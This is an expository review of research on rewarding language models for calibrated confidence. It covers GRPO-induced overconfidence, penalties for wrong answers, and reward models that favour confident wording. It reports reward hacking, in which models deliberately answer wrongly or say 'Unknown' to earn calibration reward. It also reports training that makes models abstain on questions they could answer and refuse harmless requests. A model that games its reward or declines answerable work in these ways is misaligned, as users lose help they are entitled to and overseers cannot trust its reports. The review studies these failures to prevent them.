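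The table leaves out Qwen 3 on DeepMath, where something went wrong. The penalties are calculated from the formulas, assuming the model's true chance of being right is 70%. The calibration biases were measured in the tests after training, and negative values mean overconfidence.

| Reward | Penalty for stating 90% | Penalty for stating 50% | Average calibration bias | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
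| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.59 to −0.32 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | −0.26 | −0.39 to −0.08 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | −0.08 | −0.21 to −0.01 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.028 | 0.033 | −0.08 | −0.16 to +0.03 |
| Brier-1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | −0.05 | −0.15 to +0.06 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.056 | 0.046 | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.02 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −0.04 | −0.16 to +0.04 |
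| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | −0.05 | −0.18 to +0.03 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that rewards nearer the overconfident end tend to produce more overconfident models, and the averages support this. The reason is less clear, because nearly all of the change happens in the first three rows, where the penalties are growing in both directions. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes a model about a tenth as much as Brier-1 does for the same mistake. When penalties are this small, a model that starts out overconfident has little to gain from correcting itself, regardless of which direction the reward penalizes more.

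The models started out overconfident. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5 answered about 25% of the BigMath questions correctly while stating an average confidence of about 95%. Training on correctness alone raised its accuracy to 67% and its average confidence to 99%. Its calibration bias improved from −0.70 to −0.32 because its accuracy rose much more than its confidence could. Average confidence rose under this reward in all seven combinations, although the reward does not depend on confidence. This may be because the models' more confident answers were already somewhat more likely to be right, so rewarding right answers also reinforced the confident wording that came with them.

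Comparing Overconfidence-4 with Underconfidence-4 is a fairer test of the lean, because their weights are mirror images apart from their overall scale. In five of the six combinations, the model trained with Underconfidence-4 was less overconfident or more underconfident than the one trained with Overconfidence-4, and the average difference was 0.04. Noisy reporting would produce a difference of roughly that size. If a model's reports scattered by 0.15 on either side of its target, the best target for a true 70% would be about 66% under Underconfidence-4 and 72% under Overconfidence-4. With the milder lean of k = 1, the averages are nearly equal (−0.081 and −0.077), and the individual comparisons go both ways. Tan and colleagues report one run for each combination, so differences of a few hundredths could also be due to chance.

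### Less overconfident, seldom underconfident

Despite their names, the rewards at the underconfident end of the spectrum mostly did not produce underconfident models. Tan and colleagues trained 21 models with these three rewards across all seven combinations, and only three were underconfident overall, by 0.03 to 0.04, all of them Qwen 2.5 on mathematics. The most underconfident model in the whole spectrum, at +0.06, was Gemma trained with Brier-1, which penalises both errors equally.

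Some of the remaining overconfidence probably arises because HotpotQA's test set contains only hard questions, while its training set mixes easy, medium and hard ones. A model that learned to state the right confidence for the mixture would be overconfident on the test. All the models trained on HotpotQA were overconfident on the test by at least 0.11.

An average can also hide large errors within groups of questions. Qwen 2.5, trained on BigMath with Brier-1, had a calibration bias of only −0.02 and an ECE of 0.024. On the easiest third of the questions, it was right 95% of the time but stated 86% confidence. On the hardest third, it was right 31% of the time but stated 50%. The model would therefore look badly overconfident if tested only on hard questions and underconfident if tested only on easy ones. Neither result would show an effect of the reward, because any model that can only partly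 tell hard questions from easy ones will show this pattern, even if it is well calibrated overall.

Qwen 3 on DeepMath did not follow the trend. From the overconfident end to the underconfident end, its calibration biases were −0.45, −0.10, −0.19, −0.27, −0.06, −0.35, −0.07 and −0.06. Tan and colleagues trace this to badly formatted output. The three rewards with the worst biases (correctness only, Overconfidence-1 and Underconfidence-1) were also the ones under which more than half of the test responses were invalid. When a response was unreadable, the researchers asked the model for its final answer in a short follow-up, without letting it reason further. This would lower accuracy without necessarily lowering confidence, and so look like overconfidence. The models had followed the format at least 90% of the time by the end of training, and the researchers do not know why they failed to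 do so in testing. They suggest that the responses ran too long and were cut off, or that a change in sampling temperature between training and testing disrupted the output.

Three other runs went wrong when Qwen 2.5 was training on HotpotQA-Modified under the correctness-only, Brier-1 and Overconfidence-1 rewards. Its average stated confidence settled at about 10% for hundreds of steps, even as its accuracy improved. Its written explanations often expressed high confidence in the same answers. Tan and colleagues think the model confused the 0-to-100 scale with a 0-to-10 scale. They excluded these runs and repeated them, and the problem mostly did not return.

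Brier-1 could have reinforced this mistake. A model that is right 40% of the time loses about 0.30 in expected reward by stating 95% instead of 40%, but only about 0.09 by stating 10%, so moving from 95% to 10% is a large improvement. The stated numbers alone suggested extreme underconfidence, but the model's explanations suggested the opposite, so a stated belief can be wrong because training has attached the wrong number to it.

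### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

A reward that encourages honest confidence reports can still be unsafe, because the model also controls its answer. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they worked out exactly which rewards encourage it.

Under the Brier score alone, a model with a 40% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 40%, which gives −0.24. If it writes nonsense and states 0%, it gets 0, which is better. Brier-1 adds a point for each correct answer. A model that tries to answer and honestly states its chance p of being right then gets p² on average, or 0.16 here, which is more than the 0 it would still get for nonsense.

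Whether honest effort earns more than giving up depends on the size of the bonus relative to the penalty. "Brier-2" keeps the bonus at one point but doubles the Brier penalty. The expected reward for honest effort is then 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. It is −0.12 at p = 0.3 and 0.28 at p = 0.7, while giving up earns 0. "Log-1" adds one point for a correct answer to the logarithmic score, and under it giving up earns more whenever p is below about 0.65.

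Under any reward that makes honest reports optimal, an honest model's expected reward rises with its ability wherever f(c), the reward for a right answer at confidence c, is greater than g(c), the reward for a wrong one. The gap between f and g never shrinks as c increases, so it is enough to check it at zero confidence. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there, the model cannot gain by answering wrongly. Brier-1 meets this condition, since both answers earn 0. Brier-2 does not, because the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns 0.

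The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen 2.5 answered correctly after training.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA-Modified, both relevant passages present | One missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4 | 42.4 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier-1 | 66.8 | 40.6 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Brier-2 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Log-1 | 63.4 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
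| Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The model stopped answering altogether when it was rewarded only for calibration or only with the logarithmic score. Though useless, these models had the lowest ECE in the BigMath comparison, at 0.005.

Under Brier-2 on HotpotQA-Modified, the model lost accuracy selectively, as the theory predicts. It kept most of its accuracy when it had both passages it needed and lost more than half when it had neither. Tan and colleagues picked three questions from the last training batch to illustrate the behaviour and looked at eight attempts at each. On one question, the model named the same company all eight times, with a confidence of 60 or 70. On another, it answered with some version of "Unknown" all eight times, with a confidence of 0. On the third, it gave up six times and guessed "Hog" twice, with confidences of 60 and 70.

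Qwen 2.5's accuracy on DeepMath collapsed completely under Brier-2, while its accuracy on BigMath hardly changed. The starting accuracies may explain this, though Tan and colleagues leave the question open. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5 answered fewer than 20% of DeepMath questions correctly at every level of difficulty, far below the 50% above which trying earns more reward than giving up. On the easiest third of BigMath it started at 45%, so many individual questions would have been above 50%. The other models mostly behaved as predicted, though Gemma did not lose accuracy under Log-1 and Qwen 3 did not give up on DeepMath.

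The stated belief of a model trained this way is accurate, since "Unknown" has no chance of being the right answer. But the model looks extremely cautious, so an observer might think that it underestimates its own knowledge. The reward has raised the chance of success that makes a question worth attempting from anything above zero to one half. Fixed penalties for wrong answers can also cause this kind of threshold shift.

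A weaker form of the same effect may occur even under safe rewards. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an average reward of 0.10 under the correctness-only reward, 0.01 under Brier-1 and 0.005 under the Brier-log hybrid. The last two averages are still positive, but so small that training may hardly encourage guessing. Before training, Qwen 3 abstained on 13% of the HotpotQA-Modified questions. Training on correctness alone cut this to about 3%, while Brier-1 and the hybrid left it at about 13%. Accuracy on the questions with both relevant passages missing was 21% under the correctness-only reward, 19% under Brier-1 and 18% under the hybrid. Gemma's abstention rates were too erratic to support the same conclusion, ranging from 0.2% under Overconfidence-1000 to 21% under Overconfidence-1.

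### One reward for correctness and calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced Brier-1 in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and call training with it RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They proved that the reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states its true chance of being right. The proof extends to other bounded proper scoring rules. It does not cover the logarithmic score, whose penalty for a confident mistake has no limit and can therefore make a wrong answer the better choice.

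They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with relevant passages removed. They compared it with the untrained model and with one trained with only the correctness reward. They also tested all three models on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
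|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward cost almost no accuracy. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, it reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10.

The correctness-only model, which was trained in the usual way, had an ECE of 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other tasks. These equal the shares of questions it got wrong, which is how a model would score if it claimed certainty every time. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, its calibration was still better than the untrained model's, because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the other tasks, accuracy barely moved and calibration got worse. So whether training on correctness appears to help or harm calibration depends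 on how much it raises accuracy on the test questions. However, this model did not have to state its confidence during training and was asked for it only at the test.

The model trained with RLCR was much less well calibrated on the other tasks, where its ECE was 0.21, seven times its error on the task it had trained on. Damani and colleagues also trained a second, equally large model to judge the first one's answers. This worked nearly as well as RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. A linear probe on the correctness-only model's activations reached 0.10 on HotpotQA but only 0.38 elsewhere. These activations therefore still contained information about correctness, even though the model always expressed certainty. But the probe was trained on outcomes, so it may not have found a probability that the model itself used.

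*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes training reasoning and confidence separately. Tan and colleagues cite it for the warning that training for calibration alone can reduce accuracy. In their own experiments, a single reward shaped the whole response, so a penalty meant for the confidence also changed the reasoning and the answer. In principle, separate training prevents this kind of reward hacking, because if the answer is rewarded only for being correct, the model gains nothing by giving up a correct answer.

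According to Tan and colleagues, Ma and colleagues penalize a model by the distance between its stated confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. Without smoothing, the penalty would be the distance between the stated confidence and the actual outcome, which would encourage claims of certainty. Smoothing can remove most of that incentive. For example, if the measure were the share of correct answers in eight attempts at the same question, the best confidence to state would be the median of that share. If the model's true accuracy is 70%, that median is 75%, so a small incentive to exaggerate remains.

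### Overconfidence from the training algorithm

Even a proper reward can produce extreme overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studied models that predict the probability of a yes-or-no event whose outcome is partly random. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This is unweighted cross-entropy with its sign reversed, so it treats "yes" and "no" alike, and any bias from noisy reports should have been towards underconfidence.

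Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. The "language model" only learned, for each category, how often to choose each of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%. They trained it with several algorithms, including Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason.

With GRPO, the model predicted 1% for every category whose true rate was below one half and 99% for every category above it. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239. When Bereket and Leskovec removed the algorithm's division by a standard deviation, ECE fell to 0.002. Two other common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, also gave well-calibrated predictions. Accuracy was 75% in every case because it treats predictions of 60% and 99% the same, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

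The result held for a real language model. The researchers used data from a large laboratory experiment to train the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 to predict whether suppressing a given gene in human cells would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. On gene suppressions not included in training, ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

The trouble comes from how GRPO reinforces responses. It samples a group of responses to the same question, scores each one, subtracts the group's average score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

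Suppose that an event has a true probability of 70%, and that half of the responses in a group predict 70% and half predict 90%. If the event happens, the 90% predictions score −0.105 and the 70% predictions score −0.357. The bolder ones are therefore 0.126 above the group's average. If the event does not happen, they score −2.303 against −1.204, which puts them 0.549 below the average. Without the division, the expected signal for a prediction of 90% is

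0.7 × 0.126 − 0.3 × 0.549 = −0.077

so training makes it less likely, as it should. But the standard deviation of the scores is 0.126 when the event happens and 0.549 when it does not. After the division, the bolder predictions are one unit above average in one case and one unit below it in the other:

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4

Training now makes the prediction of 90% more likely because the division has removed the information about how badly each prediction failed. In this example, the only information left is how often each prediction scored higher than the other, and for a likely event the more confident prediction does so more often. By the same arithmetic, training then favors 95% over 90%, and so on up to 99%.

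The distortion is weaker in groups with more varied predictions. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that it is almost absent while a model spreads its predictions evenly over the whole range, and appears once they gather on one side of 0.5. The scores then vary more when the less likely outcome occurs, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it. More confident predictions increase this imbalance, which makes the predictions more confident still. They found the same pattern when they repeated the calculation with the Brier score, but they did not train a model with it.

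The GRPO models were overconfident about both "yes" and "no", although the two errors cost the same. Unequal costs would have pushed all the predictions towards the same answer. Tan and colleagues left out the division in all their runs for this reason, so the division cannot have caused their models' overconfidence.

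## Language models penalised for wrong answers

Tan and colleagues penalised models for misstating their confidence. A more direct approach is to penalise wrong answers and let the model abstain. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. This is closer to the conditions of error management theory, because the penalty depends only on what the model does and nothing rewards it for an accurate probability.

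If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p − L × (1 − p) on average. Answering therefore pays only when p is above

L / (1 + L)

The break-even probability of being correct is 0.5 for a penalty of L = 1, 0.75 for L = 3 and 0.9 for L = 9. A model that gets a certain kind of question right 80% of the time should answer it under a penalty of 3, because it would gain 0.2 points on average. Under a penalty of 9 it should abstain, because answering would lose 1 point on average.

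A model trained with penalties for wrong answers may abstain often because the penalty is high enough to make abstaining correct. But training may instead have lowered the model's estimate of its own ability, which would be belief distortion. Or learning may have failed because a model that stops answering gets no further evidence that its answers would have been right, as in the hot stove effect. To rule out the first explanation, researchers have to measure how often the model would have been right on the questions it declined and compare that rate with the threshold for answering.

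### A single penalty

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents. For comparison, they trained another copy that also lost a point for abstaining.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
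| Abstention loses 1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstention earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Letting the model abstain freely cut wrong answers by 20.1 points and right answers by only 3.7. If the two trained models differ only in which questions they decline, the abstaining model would have been right on about 16% of the extra questions it declined, far below the 50% threshold. It abstained on 84.5% of the hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly.

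Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstention. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 set the confidence threshold for answering at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the models abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 percentage points and wrong answers by 3.6, so about 63% of the newly declined questions would have had right answers. This share lies between the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, as expected if training only moved the threshold. When the reward rose from −0.5 to 0, the share was only 13%, which suggests that the model with the lowest threshold was still answering questions it should have declined.

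In one version, Wei and colleagues graded answers with simple rules instead of a language model, and the trained model abstained on 96.4% of questions and got none right. They attribute this to the cruder grading. If a model is right 80% of the time but the grader accepts only 60% of its right answers, the model is rewarded as if it were right 48% of the time, and abstaining becomes the better choice. Excess caution can therefore come from faulty scores even when the model responds to them correctly.

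### A separate model for each penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call their version of this training Reinforced Hesitation. They trained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. The penalty for a wrong answer was 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20, depending on the copy, and nearly everything else was the same.

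Without a penalty, the model answered almost every puzzle and was right 84% of the time. With penalties of 1, 2 and 10, the models were right on 95%, 97% and more than 99% of the puzzles they answered. Under the moderate penalties they abstained on about 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones.

The harshest penalties led to excessive abstention. With L = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 of training, then fell to 10% by step 300. With L = 20, the model eventually abstained on everything. A penalty of 20 does not justify constant abstention, which earns 0. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the model trained with L = 10 under that penalty, it earned an average of 0.56 per puzzle. The length limit may have contributed. Before training, the model exceeded the limit on about 90% of hard puzzles and 25% of easy ones, and each such response lost half of L, or 10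 points when L = 20. Until the model learned to finish its reasoning in time, abstaining was an easy way to avoid that loss.

Almost the same behaviour was reasonable on medical exam questions, where a model trained with L = 10 abstained 99.6% of the time. The model trained with L = 5 answered only 7% of these questions and got 87% of those right. At that accuracy, its answers would have lost points overall under a penalty of 10.

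Mohamadi and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models and gave each model 16 attempts at each of 2,538 competition mathematics problems. They then checked how often the model trained without a penalty was right on the problems that a given model declined at least half the time.

| Penalty | Threshold | Problems mostly declined | Unpenalised model right on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 154 | 34% |
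| 2 | 67% | 200 | 41% |
| 5 | 83% | 321 | 55% |
| 10 | 91% | 878 | 75% |

Every average is below the threshold, so declining all the problems in each group was better than letting the unpenalised model answer them all. But an average of 75% could include hundreds of problems that the model could solve every time. When Mohamadi and colleagues looked for the most cautious behaviour on the logic puzzles, they found two puzzles that the unpenalised model solved on every attempt but the model trained with L = 10 declined about 70% of the time. The L = 10 model also always declined a puzzle that the unpenalised model solved in 86% of attempts, but abstaining was justified there because 86% is below the 91% threshold.

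### Training that ends in constant abstention

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can make a model abstain on questions it answers well. The training includes the usual penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, which developers expect to prevent extreme drift.

Suppose that the model answers a question with probability a, and let v be the log-odds of answering. The reward pushes v up or down with a strength of

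a(1 − a) × [(1 + L)q − L]

where q is the chance that the answer is right, and the square brackets contain the average gain from answering. The pull towards the original model has a strength of

β × a(1 − a) × (v₀ − v)

where v₀ is the original log-odds and β is the weight of the penalty for departing from it. Both expressions contain a(1 − a), which shrinks to nothing as the model stops answering.

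For example, suppose L = 3, β = 0.01, and the model originally answered a question 88% of the time and is right 90% of the time when it answers. If it now answers half the time, the reward pushes it towards answering with a strength of 0.15, and the pull towards the original model adds 0.005. If it answers one time in a thousand, these fall to 0.0006 and 0.00009, although the model is much further from the original. The total penalty for departing from the original model is also limited. For abstaining every time, it is β × ln(1 / 0.12), or about 0.02 points.

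So a model that has stopped answering tends not to start again. But the reward favours answering this question, so the initial push towards silence must come from other questions. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 20% of the time on the rest. With L = 3, answering gains 0.6 on the easier half and loses 2.2 on the harder half, an average loss of 0.8. If the model cannot learn to answer one half more often than the other, the losses on the harder questions also make it stop answering the easier ones. With L = 1, answering everything gains 0.1 on average, so the model is not pushed towards silence.

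In Che and colleagues' analysis, a model collapses into not answering only if answering every question loses reward on average, all questions share a limited internal signal, and the model can choose to abstain during training. The average reward rises towards zero as the model answers fewer questions, so the training curve appears to show progress. The model can recover, but this can take an extremely long time.

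They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, using a mixture of factual questions on which answering everything lost points. In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering 500 separate questions that it knew well fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. For at least 432 of the 500 questions, they could show with 95% confidence that its accuracy was above the threshold.

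In a control run with the reward signal removed from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. The penalties on hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering easy ones. At the end of training, the reward gradient in the collapsed model was zero and the pull was almost zero, as the analysis predicts. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast. That model answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, then recovered on most of the questions it could answer correctly.

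GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a different error. Once a model rarely answers, a group of eight responses typically contains at most one answer. After the division, that answer scores +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the value of L. The effective penalty is therefore 1, which moves the threshold to 0.5. For a model trained with L = 9, this encourages answers with only a 60% chance of being right.

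Che and colleagues note that *TruthRL* used a penalty of 1, which the division leaves unchanged, and that answering everything may not have lost points in its training data. That fits the results with retrieved documents, where the copy that almost never abstained was right 60% of the time. It fits less well with a Qwen model that Wei and colleagues trained without documents. There, the copy that almost never abstained was right only 35% of the time, so answering everything would have lost points on average. Yet the abstaining copy still answered a third of the questions and got 74% of those right, so an average loss is evidently not enough to cause collapse. Collapse can also happen without the pull, since Mohamadi and colleagues had switched it off in their puzzle experiments and the model with L = 20 still stopped answering.

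The proposed fix is to make the model answer every question during training, reward it for correctness and accurate confidence reports, and apply the threshold only after training. Che and colleagues recommend weighting correctness more heavily than the Brier score, because Brier-1, which weights them equally, gives a model almost no reward for improving on questions it rarely gets right.

With the repair, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the larger model's reached 94%. The confidence came from a probe on the model's activations, so the experiments do not show that written confidence would work as well. Written confidence did less well in a test by Mohamadi and colleagues, who applied a 91% threshold to the confidence stated by a model trained with RLCR. That model answered 43% of the mathematics problems correctly, compared with 63% for their own model with L = 10,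 and the two gave similar numbers of wrong answers.

### One model for many thresholds

A model trained under one penalty suits only one threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single mathematics model with penalties from 0 to 10, stating the penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models.

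In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) used a method they call RLEC to make one model respond much more strongly. The prompt states a target t, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t), which makes t the confidence threshold for answering.

They traced an earlier failure by Wu and colleagues to the same division in GRPO. If half the responses in a group are wrong and half are abstentions, the division turns their rewards into −1 and +1 whether L is 1 or 9. Most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so the target had little effect on learning. The division cannot explain the weak response that Mohamadi and colleagues found, because they had already left it out.

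He and colleagues also multiplied all the rewards for a target t by (1 − t)ᵇ, which keeps the threshold the same but stops the highest targets from dominating training. They raised b gradually from 0 to 1. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the targets but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply, while with b fixed at 1 it barely distinguished them.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model was trained on 30,000 mathematics and general knowledge questions, then tested on eight sets of questions. As the target accuracy rose from 0.1 to 0.9, average abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and average accuracy on the answered questions rose from 68% to 81%. At the highest target, then, the model answered too readily on average. The problem was worst on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, where accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 0.38 across all targets.

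The model showed little sign of lost ability. When told to answer everything (a target of 0), it answered 57.4% of all the test questions correctly, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only for correctness. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, raising the target from a low level removed many wrong answers and almost no right ones. Its accuracy on the problems it answered generally met or exceeded the target, even for targets between 0.90 and 0.95, which it had not seen in training. It may still have declined some problems it could solve reliably, since an overcautious model would also exceed the target.

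### Does the model underestimate itself?

Forced answers can show that a model abstains too often, and the control run by Che and colleagues shows that penalties on other questions can cause this. Neither shows what the model believes about its own ability. With L = 3, one model could estimate its chances of being right correctly and answer when they exceed 0.75. Another could, like Agent B, distort its odds, in this case by dividing them by three, and answer when the resulting probability exceeds 0.5. Both models would choose to answer the same questions, and their forced answers would be right equally often.

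Separating them requires a measure of confidence. Wei and colleagues grouped their model's outputs by confidence and found that, after training, confidence was higher and the confident outputs included fewer wrong answers. This is only weak evidence against a general loss of confidence, because the outputs included abstentions. A model can assign high confidence to "I don't know" because it assigns a low probability to answering correctly.

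Mohamadi and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models wrote before 44 abstentions on the logic puzzles. The model cited time or effort in 59% of cases and described the puzzle as too hard for it in 23%. Models trained with L = 10 cited difficulty more often than those trained with L = 1 or 2. They may have learned to underestimate their own ability, but training also reinforces whatever words precede a rewarded abstention, whether or not those words describe the reason for it.

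RLEC allows a cleaner test because the stakes can change while the model and the question stay the same. Researchers could ask the model how likely it is to be right under targets of 0.1 and 0.9, then compare both reports with its accuracy when the target is 0. If both reports are too low by the same amount, training may have lowered the model's estimate of its own accuracy, but showing that would require a comparison with the model before training.

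## Models before and after training on human preferences and safety

In the abstention experiments, researchers chose the penalty for a wrong answer. When developers train a chatbot on human judgements, nobody specifies how much worse one mistake is than another. The penalties instead depend on the preferences of the people making the judgements, who may not realise that they are setting them.

### How preferences become costs

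In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer the raters will choose. A reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single score R instead of text. Its training minimises

−ln σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose raters prefer a plain answer to a hedged version of it three times out of four. The loss is then lowest when the plain version scores ln 3, or about 1.1 points, higher than the hedged one, so the chatbot gets that much less reward each time it hedges.

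*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined preference data used for RLHF and found that people are biased against uncertain language. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues, without new data, that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one.

Let p be the chance that an answer is right. If hedging lowers the score of a right answer by a and raises the score of a wrong one by d, it raises the expected score only when p is below d / (a + d). This threshold is 0.5 when a and d are equal and 0.25 when a is three times d. If raters mark down hedging even in wrong answers, d is negative and hedging always lowers the expected score. A model could learn to hedge only when doing so raises its expected score, without overestimating its own accuracy.

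Safety training can penalise errors unequally in the same way. If it penalises a harmful reply 20 times as heavily as a needless refusal, refusing has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance that a request is harmful exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. Given 1,000 requests that each have a 6% chance of being harmful, the model should refuse them all, and about 940 of those refusals will be needless. A model can therefore refuse many harmless requests and still judge accurately how likely each request is to be harmful.

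### Reward models that favour confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on pairs of identical answers, one with a high confidence score attached (7 to 10) and the other with a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer had been the better or the worse one in its original pair. When reward rises with stated confidence for both right and wrong answers, a model gets the most reward by always stating full confidence.

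The bias persists in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one at the top of a standard leaderboard. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

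Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by removing a single direction from the reward model's activations that separated hedged answers from plain ones. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%, so the preference for plain wording apparently contributed little to judging the quality of answers. Fein and colleagues did not examine whether chatbots trained with these reward models become overconfident.

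Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. They then trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. One copy learned from the original reward model and the other from the corrected one. When the models answered without reasoning first, the copy trained with the corrected reward model had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on all six sets of questions. On CommonsenseQA, for example, its ECE was 0.12, compared with 0.22 for the other copy, although both were right about 77% of the time.

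The two copies differed only in their reward model, so this is good evidence that a reward model's bias can distort a model's stated beliefs. It does not show whether the model's internal beliefs also changed.

### Confidence before and after training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the best-known source for the claim that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that post-training makes them less so, even when it improves accuracy.

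The pattern is less uniform when models state their confidence in words. Leng and colleagues found that models gave mostly high confidence scores after preference training but used a wider range before it. Yet in their runs, ordinary RLHF lowered the Llama model's ECE in nine of twelve comparisons. On grade-school mathematics with written reasoning, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Both ECE values are close to the share of wrong answers, so the model stated almost complete confidence before and after training and only its accuracy improved, as with the correctness-only model of Damani and colleagues.

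Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found much larger changes in the probabilities that models assign to their own words. They tested five small open models on about 22,000 factual questions, before and after post-training. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts. "Near-certain" means a confidence of at least 95%.

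| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Near-certain answers that were wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Before post-training, 3% to 4% of the models' near-certain answers were wrong, about as many as their confidence implied. Afterwards, the models gave two to four times as many near-certain answers and 10% to 26% of those were wrong, so the number of near-certain errors rose 10- to 35-fold. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, but this drop accounts for less than half of the rise in expected calibration error (ECE).

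Some of the change came from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave three of the trained models the same bare prompts as the untrained ones, near-certain errors were still 4.1 to 13.7 times as common as before training, so the rest came from changes in the models themselves.

Unequal costs need not be the cause. Huang and colleagues followed one family of Llama models through successive stages of training. The model's word choices already became more certain after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers. Preference training then widened the gap between the probability of the chosen answer and those of its rivals.

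One form of preference training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and applies the same kind of loss directly to the chatbot. The loss always falls as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.018 at a gap of 4, even if the rater only slightly preferred one answer. Limiting the gap during longer training of Mistral 7B reduced near-certain errors by up to 35.3% compared with ordinary DPO. Rewarding wider gaps, like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, produces overconfidence without penalising one kind of error more than the other.

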